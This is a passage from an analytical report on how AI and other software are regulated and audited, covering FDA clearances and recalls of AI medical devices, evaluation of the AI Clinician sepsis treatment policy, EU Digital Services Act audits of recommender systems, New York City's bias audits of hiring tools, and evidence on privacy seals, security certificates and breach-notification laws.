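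*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not say how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes, and that the EU's separate law on medical devices, which manufacturers must also obey, has no concept matching "substantial modification". Afdideh and colleagues find no EU procedure equivalent to the FDA's plans. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that companies other than the provider may modify a system or put it to a new, high-risk use. It says such changes are particularly hard to judge for general-purpose and agentic systems because their intended purpose is less clear.

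None of this has been tested in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### Recalls as evidence about approval

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring a medical device to market through a route called 510(k) by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 96.7% had taken this route. Details of a study were available for only 53.3% of the devices, and only six had a randomised trial. Similarity to a device without AI is weak evidence that a learned model is accurate, but Muehlematter, Bluethgen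 and Vokinger traced the chains of older devices in 2023 and found that more than a third of AI devices descended from one without AI.

The FDA has at least prevented one source of drift in these chains. A company that wants to show its product is similar to a device with a change control plan must compare the product with the device's version from before any changes under the plan.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Most recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times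 the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures, although the data came from the FDA's public records. A better reason for caution is that another study, which followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024, found a weaker link. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with such information, but the uncertainty interval, 0.84 to 3.52, included 1, which would mean no difference.

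Even a solid link would be hard to interpret. A recall happens only when someone notices a fault and acts on it, so a device without recalls may be good or may have few users. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study and accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may explain the difference, but public companies may also have more devices in use and larger departments that look for faults. A manufacturer may have validated a device without reporting the validation. The study also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, a serious omission because updates can fix faults in these products.

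Dubin and colleagues found in 2021 that devices which had passed the FDA's strictest review were more likely to be recalled than devices cleared for their similarity to existing ones. The FDA reserves its strictest review for the most dangerous devices, so the difference does not show that strict review makes devices worse. Recall data also cannot show how many bad devices the FDA kept off the market, because every device in the data had passed.

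Recall and incident data also miss slow decline. Afdideh and colleagues note that if a model becomes a little less accurate each month as patients change, no single event requires a report. They tested an automatic check on real records from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every switch to the second hospital and raised no false alarms at the first. The check can detect a change in the patients, but not a change in how the same kind of patient responds.

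Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would suit changing software better than permanent ones.

### Reviewing a treatment policy: the AI Clinician

Most of the devices in these studies analyse images. Systems that use RL to choose treatments are harder to review. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a proof of concept that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors use both to treat the low blood pressure that results, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) explains that they still disagree about the right balance.

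*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

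A reviewer would probably like that reward, because survival is hard to fake and is much closer to what patients want than minutes watched are to what viewers want. But the reward scores a patient who needs dialysis for life the same as one who recovers fully. It also arrives once, after many decisions, so it carries little information about which dose helped. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, treat the evaluation of individual treatments as a central difficulty and propose a reward that also includes indicators from treatment guidelines. Such a reward gives earlier feedback but reintroduces proxies. For example, a system rewarded for normal blood pressure may achieve it with drugs that harm the patient in other ways.

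A reviewer would worry more about the evidence that the advice worked, which came from old records of doctors who had never seen it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when prescribers "followed" the AI Clinician's suggestions, but this means only that the doctor's dose happened to match.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Of 200 patients, 100 are mildly ill and 100 severely ill. 10% of the mild group and 40% of the severe group die, whatever dose they receive. The system always recommends a low dose, and doctors give one to 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones. Among the 100 patients whose dose matched the advice, $80\times0.1+20\times0.4=16$ die, compared with 34 of the other 100. Following the advice appears to halve mortality, but only because most of the patients whose dose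 matched it were mildly ill.

Statisticians can correct for this by giving each patient a weight:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the system would have chosen the recorded dose $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\mu$ is the probability that the doctors would have, and the product runs over all $H$ decisions. If the system always recommends one particular dose in each state, a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors match the advice 30% of the time and each patient involves ten decisions. The chance of a complete match is $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million, so we would expect 0.1 usable patients in 17,083 records. Evaluators can avoid this by letting the policy sometimes choose other doses, but then they are testing a somewhat different policy. The weights also correct only for differences that are in the records.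 If a doctor gave more fluid because a patient looked grey, and nobody recorded that, the formula can't adjust for it.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards that any doctor would recognise. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than human doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the other. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous doses and retrained the system, which made it safer with no apparent loss of performance. Changing the reward was sensible, but it would probably have required a new application under an FDA plan that listed only retraining.

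Researchers have since tested the advice prospectively on doctors. In the 2023 experiment, they gave intensive-care doctors 24 patient scenarios and found that the AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not shift them further. The quality of the advice matters more if it changes what doctors prescribe, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether it affects survival.

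Software that only warns of sepsis has gone further into clinical use. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a prospective study of one such system, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, though clinicians who respond quickly may also differ in other ways. When outsiders checked the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, it caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

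A randomised trial of a treatment policy would avoid these problems, but only for the version it tested. If the outcome is 90-day survival, each patient must be followed for three months. A manufacturer that retrained every six months would probably replace the policy before the trial ended.

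## Mandatory audits of platforms in the EU and hiring tools in New York City

Companies can use software that ranks videos in the EU or job applicants in New York City without anyone's approval, but an outside auditor has to examine it every year. These rules are lighter than those for medical devices, where the FDA decides whether a product may go on sale.

### Article 37 and the choice of auditor

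The DSA, the law behind the European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors reach a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report within three months of the audit's end, according to a summary by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

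The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform picks the audit firm, signs the contract, and checks for itself that the firm is independent and competent. It must not influence the firm's methods or conclusions, and it must give the firm access to its algorithmic systems, its testing environments and staff who can explain them. Guidehouse had much less access when it checked Meta's housing ads.

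The audit criteria are a weak point because auditors base them on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the rules call for an opinion of "positive with comments". Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* notes, for example, that Facebook takes "without undue delay" in one of the provisions on complaints to mean 72 hours. An auditor who preferred 24 hours could say so in a comment, and Facebook would still pass.

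### What platforms must disclose about a recommender

In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) describes the two articles that deal directly with recommender systems. Under Article 27, a platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also let users switch easily between the versions it offers. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling.

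Neither article requires a platform to publish its reward. The video app from the first section could write: "We rank videos by how long we expect you to watch and how likely you are to regret it. Watching time usually counts for more." That description is true whether the regret penalty is 7 or 10, but the app shows video A at 7 and video B at 10. The law applies to the objective mainly through the systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, which extend to risks from recommender systems.

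### The first round of audits

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared EY's reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's report on TikTok, and found that the auditors had checked the same duties in quite different ways.

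| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users can change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No ads based on profiling for minors | Reported that the sorting of users by age was reasonably accurate, without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
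| No ads targeted with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

None of the three checks on sensitive data would catch a system that infers from someone's viewing that they are ill and uses that to choose their ads. Campaign groups had also complained that the version of Facebook's feed without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY checked Facebook's feed settings, but Holznagel finds no mention of this problem in its report.

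Solarova and colleagues also noticed that an auditor's candour could hurt the platform it audited. TikTok got a worse result after KPMG admitted what it could not verify, while EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion based on claims that EY did not back with figures. The sample is small, and Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so the missing figures may be in the confidential annexes.

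Auditors were even more reluctant to judge systemic risk. Most checked that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, but did not judge whether it had identified the right ones. If the Commission was already investigating a platform's compliance with a duty, EY and KPMG usually gave no conclusion on that duty. Albert counts four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) whose auditors declined to give an opinion on systemic risk for this reason. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for these gaps, and argues that an audit is especially relevant where a regulator already suspects a breach.

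EY states in its report on YouTube that it gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte, and he describes the three firms' position as a white flag.

The exception was FTI Consulting, which audited X. It reached conclusions despite an open investigation, and it was the only auditor to give negative ones on systemic risk. Among other things, it faulted X's assessment of how its recommender contributed to those risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, saying the Commission might later disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors before the second round.

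Albert believes X chose a firm it could expect to withhold its opinions. Whatever X's motive, other auditors can see that a critical report may cost them a client. FTI's report, which X (2024) published, leaves out duties for which there was too little evidence. Chapman notes that FTI could not run the substantive tests it had planned for X's recommender algorithm because the necessary resources were lacking.

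### The auditors' side

Auditors have some good reasons for caution. The DSA leaves many of its terms undefined, and EY wrote in its Facebook report that it had to supplement many duties with Meta's own definitions. The Commission's rules require "reasonable" assurance, which means a high level of confidence, but set no threshold for the evidence. An auditor who passes a platform shortly before the Commission finds a breach could face a lawsuit or professional sanctions. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, therefore advised auditors not to give a conclusion in many such cases, since the Commission may hold evidence the auditors haven't seen. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, expected platforms and auditors to agree on how to interpret the criteria only by the second round of audits.

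This defence is fair for a duty as open-ended as reducing systemic risk, but much less convincing for a feed setting, which an auditor can test by switching off profiling, then closing and reopening the app.

### Signs of improvement

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. For the articles on recommender systems, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative in the first round, depending on the provision, and none were in the second. Many platforms still explained too little about how they weight their parameters.

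KPMG is assessing its own profession here, and its three types of conclusion add up to 100%, so the overall figures leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, for example, 30% of the platforms got a positive conclusion, 43% a positive one with comments and 9% a negative one, while auditors could not conclude for 17%. The average can therefore improve when a difficult case is left out. In the year after X replaced FTI, BDO gave it only positive conclusions, some with comments, but a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open.

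The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the platforms' own second-round risk assessments and found no baseline metrics, amplification rates or analysis of what would have happened under a different design. They describe the round as "consolidation" rather than part of a learning process. Both accounts could be right if the paperwork has improved faster than the measurement. In one second-round audit, the auditor did give a negative conclusion on infinite scroll, which holds users' attention, and on time-limited offers, under the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

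Platforms are now publishing the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines give cautious auditors a standard that the platform did not write. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

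### Has an audit examined what a recommender optimises?

None of these reviews describes an audit that did. EY came closest. It inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender and confirmed that the main parameters matched the published description. It also inspected Pinterest's code to see whether opting out of profiling had an effect. EY may well have seen the training objective, but Holznagel found little in its YouTube report that could count as an opinion on the recommender's design. Chapman found no indication of whether auditors had considered the input data, the predictions or the weights.

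In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's compliance with the main provisions on systemic risk, so the Commission had to assess it itself. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials described November's findings as the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

### New York's impact ratio

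New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves auditors much less discretion because it specifies what they must calculate. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that ranks CVs or scores recorded interviews. An employer may use one to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

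The main measure is the impact ratio. For a group $g$, it is

$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is $0.18/0.25=0.72$. Auditors also calculate impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. Federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool.

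Missing data can change the ratio substantially. Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 60 of them. The city's rules leave them out of the calculation and require only that the summary say how many there were. The true ratio would be 0.96 if they were all women and 0.68 if they were all men.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss disparities when an employer interviews only the top few candidates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a tool that advances twice as many men as women at one firm and the reverse at another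 can look balanced.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues reviewed 44 published audit reports. Readers can use such reports to compare groups, but an impact ratio doesn't show what the tool was trained to predict, so the law regulates the tool's output but not its objective. For example, a tool that imitates the choices of past managers and one that predicts how well people do the job could both have a ratio of 0.9.

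### 391 employers and 18 reports

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many employers are breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to publish the decision. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might use one but give more weight to a recruiter's opinion, or might be breaking the law. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but only 9% if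 200 did.

The same discretion can also skew which results companies publish. Suppose a company commissions an audit and gets a ratio of 0.5. It can publish the figure and risk a discrimination claim, or it can tell its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, and then it no longer has to publish anything. So the published ratios are probably better, on average, than the ratios of all the tools in use.

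The city did little to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17, though they could report these only as possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since people who never get an interview rarely know that software scored them.

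A missing audit is easier to interpret under the DSA because the Commission designates the platforms that need one. KPMG identified two designated platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had not published a report by December 2025.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from a randomised trial of 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants had been required to hire and pay a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. About half kept this arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

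Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, and the worst polluters cut the most. The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

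The Counter Extremism Project (CEP, 2021) proposed a similar system while the EU was still drafting the DSA. Platforms would pay into a common fund that paid the auditors, audit firms would rotate every few years, and no firm could sell consulting to a platform it audited. The EU adopted a version of the consulting ban but let platforms choose and pay their auditors. Random assignment would have prevented X from replacing FTI with a firm of its choice.

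The Gujarat scheme would need some changes to work for platforms. A technician can repeat a chimney measurement with a second instrument, but no instrument can measure whether a platform has been diligent in assessing risks to mental health. Repeat checks would work for specific claims, such as whether a user's choice of feed persists. The pool of auditors also matters, because a regulator that drew at random from EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO might still assign every platform under investigation a firm that followed the European Contact Group's advice.

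### Auditors whom nobody hired

Researchers can also audit a product without a contract and publish the results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well commercial software classified faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the results were public, and added two more companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

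| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved a lot by the second. Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit had not named, did worse than any of the three. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that being named led the companies to improve, because nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored in the first audit. The second audit also used the same photographs, so the companies could have improved more on those faces than on faces in general.

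The companies also had little to lose by fixing the fault, since customers prefer software that makes fewer mistakes. A platform that cut its reward for watch time could lose advertising revenue, so publicity alone would probably have less effect on it.

### What an audit of reward design would need to see

An auditor of reward design would need the reward itself, including its weights and time horizon, not just a plain-language description. The EU may not need a new law to give auditors of large platforms this access, because the European Commission's rules already entitle them to any information they need for the audit and to see how the algorithms work in a test environment. New York City would have to expand its law, which requires only a calculation from a tool's results.

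The auditor would also need to check that the live system follows the documented reward. The video app ranks video B above video A only if its regret penalty is above 8. It ranks a 15-minute video that half of viewers regret above a 9-minute video that a tenth of viewers regret only if the penalty is below 15. An auditor who sees the app make both choices knows that the penalty is between 8 and 15, and testing more pairs would narrow the range. The auditor must be able to see the app's predictions for each video, so outsiders can't easily do this.

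Solarova and colleagues suggest another kind of check, in which automated accounts imitate users for weeks at a time. In their example, accounts of supposed 14- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor compares how many personalised ads they see. If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors. This rule needs work, because a small test could fail to find a significant difference even on a platform that obeys the law, and a platform that profiles minors half as often as adults would pass even though the law bans profiling minors at all. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave artificially and that results are hard to replicate. Such accounts can still show what a feed does to someone who keeps watching, which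 an auditor can't see by reading the reward function.

The platform's own experiments would be more informative than either. If its engineers tried a regret penalty and dropped it, their results would show how much it reduced watch time and regret. The auditor would need the results of rejected designs as well as adopted ones, and a measure of users' welfare that the system was not trained to improve. Someone other than the platform would have to decide what result is acceptable, because otherwise the auditor would again be checking the platform against its own benchmark.

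Finally, a platform can change the reward between audits. An auditor could pick 20 dates at random from the past year and ask the platform for the reward it used on each date, along with logs to check it against. If the platform had used an undisclosed reward on 30 days of that year, the sample would have a more than 80% chance of including at least one of them.

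## Older software rules with measured results: privacy seals, security certificates, breach notices and emissions tests

The DSA's audits have produced reports for only about two years, which is too short a time to show whether the audits changed what users see. Rules for ordinary software are much older, and researchers have compared outcomes with and without some of them. That software did not use RL, but several of the rules failed because of how firms responded to being checked, and rules for RL systems would face the same problem.

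### How a privacy seal attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s, website owners began paying private organisations for seals to assure visitors that their data was safe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed the seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe ran the best-known scheme and charged up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

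| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

$$P(\text{seal}\mid\text{trustworthy})>P(\text{seal}\mid\text{untrustworthy})$$

Only 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely to have it.

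Economists call this adverse selection. Visitors can't tell a good site from a bad one, so a seal brings in more sign-ups. A site that floods people with spam gains at least as much from looking safe as an honest site does. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. TRUSTe also earned a fee when it accepted a site and nothing when it refused one (the trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat found a similar conflict of interest). It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change.

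Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because visitors were slow to learn and because worse sites could benefit from the reputations of members such as Microsoft and eBay. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The comparison is approximate because both figures are based on the sites' recent conduct.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's privacy seal mostly covered what a site disclosed about its use of data. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, found the same result when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The FTC (2015) later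 alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Its members look better in the table, but with only three bad sites the difference could be chance. Edelman writes that the advantage holds among sites with forms or downloads, yet his regression for those sites gives the BBBOnLine seal a negative coefficient. The closer checks were also slow, and the scheme had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants.

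A voluntary seal for RL systems could have the same problem. If an industry body gave a "healthy feed" seal to any video app that filed a Reward Report, a company whose app simply rewards minutes watched could write a report as easily as any other, and might want the seal more. The seal would be informative only if it were harder for bad apps to earn, for example because an independent survey had to show that few viewers regretted what they watched. That survey would cost far more than SiteAdvisor's checks, which needed no cooperation from the websites. Compulsory certification, as in aviation, removes the self-selection.

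### What a security certificate covers

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a more thorough examination than TRUSTe did, but the vendor largely decides what the laboratory examines. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists the product's security functions, the threats they should resist and the expected conditions of use. An accredited laboratory then checks the product against this target. Governments can narrow the vendor's choice by publishing standard requirements for a type of product. The traditional scale runs from level 1, which involves basic functional testing, to level 7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means stronger evidence for the vendor's claims, which can still be modest.

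Windows 2000 earned a level 4 security certificate in 2002 under requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. Microsoft continued to patch serious holes in it for years. The certificate wasn't wrong, but few buyers would have asked how secure the system was under that assumption.

A Reward Report could serve as the security target. The laboratory would then check a feed against its documented reward, as avionics are checked against their requirements under DO-178C, but would not judge whether the reward was good for a child. A Common Criteria certificate also covers only one version of a product in a stated configuration, so nightly retraining would soon make the certificate out of date.

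Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, has more outcome data. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in its *Cyber Essentials brochure* that the designers chose these controls with one kind of attack in mind, which comes from the internet and uses publicly known tools. They rejected other controls because each one made the scheme harder and more expensive. The basic certificate is based on a verified self-assessment, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

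Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, according to a minister's speech in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. An earlier figure was 80%, and CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) describes the comparison group as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. Comparing organisations with the same policy is a sensible control, but it doesn't ensure that the two groups are equally careful.

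In an invented example, careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their overall claim rate is 1.4%. If only 30% of uncertified firms are careful, their overall rate is 3.8%. The certificate therefore appears to cut claims by 63%.

Selection of this kind would have to be very strong to produce the whole 92%. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, careless firms would need a claim rate 12.5 times that of careful firms, and the ratio would have to be higher if either group were mixed. This is possible, but the scheme probably accounts for some of the 92%.

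Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, compared with none without them. The evidence that certification makes firms adopt these controls is weaker. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders, who thought they would very likely have used the controls anyway, though the consultants note that these firms may be more security-minded to begin with, or overconfident. Holders also rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The consultants read this as greater awareness, but worried firms may be more likely to apply.

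The government could settle much of this by offering free certification to a random half of the firms that wanted it and comparing the two groups' claims. Low take-up limits the total effect, whatever the effect per firm. The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate. Organisations earned 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, and about a third went on to the independently tested level, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics*.

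A short list of controls would also be attractive for RL. It might require developers to keep some oversight metrics out of the reward and to be able to reverse an update. The NCSC could test its list against known attacks, but a bad reward can cause harm without an attacker, so researchers would first have to find out which controls prevent that harm. The insurance data is perhaps the better idea to copy, because insurers lose money when a safeguard fails and so have reason to track failures.

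### Breach notices and identity theft

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law that requires organisations to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. These laws can help people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and can lead firms to invest in security to avoid the embarrassment and expense of sending a notice.

The states acted at different times, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, to compare them. They used reports of identity theft to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. In simplified form, their equation was

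$$\log(\text{thefts}_{st})=\beta\,\text{law}_{st}+\theta_s+\lambda_t+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $\text{law}_{st}$ is 1 if state $s$ has a law in half-year $t$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\theta_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states and $\lambda_t$ for nationwide changes, while $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of a law, and the published estimate is a fall of 6.1%.

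In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues put the fall in identity theft at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The fall in thefts per head was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws had no greater effect than weaker ones. The abstract reports a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the equation uses all reported identity theft. Breaches cause at most about 35% of known cases, so a 6.1% fall in the total would mean that the laws prevented roughly a sixth of the cases they could affect. That effect seems large, given that many people ignored the letters telling them about a breach. After a large breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

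Later work is divided. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used data from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant change in the number of breaches, their size or identity theft. It did find that the magnitude of identity theft fell between 2005 and 2010, so the two studies may disagree mainly about whether the effect lasted.

Results on the number of breaches are hard to interpret because breach notice laws also change how many breaches become public. If firms disclose 40 of 100 breaches before a law and 56 of 70 after it, the reported count rises by 40% while the true number falls by 30%. Researchers who compared individual firms found that those covered by the laws had fewer breaches and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

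Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied individual provisions by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, chosen to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft.

| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
| --- | --- |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
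| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Time limit for notices | −9.3% |
| Coverage of encrypted data, for instance when the key is stolen too | −11.5% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The basic figure is close to Romanosky and colleagues' estimate. It also makes sense that notices help more when they go to someone with the staff to act on them. But the more detailed results are uncertain. Kesari's summary of them gives no margins of error, and effects varied widely between states. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, using similar data, found effects in the opposite direction for time limits, encryption rules and the low-risk exemption. None of these methods fully corrects for the fact that a national firm that improves its security because of California's law also protects people in states without one, which makes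 the laws look less effective than they are.

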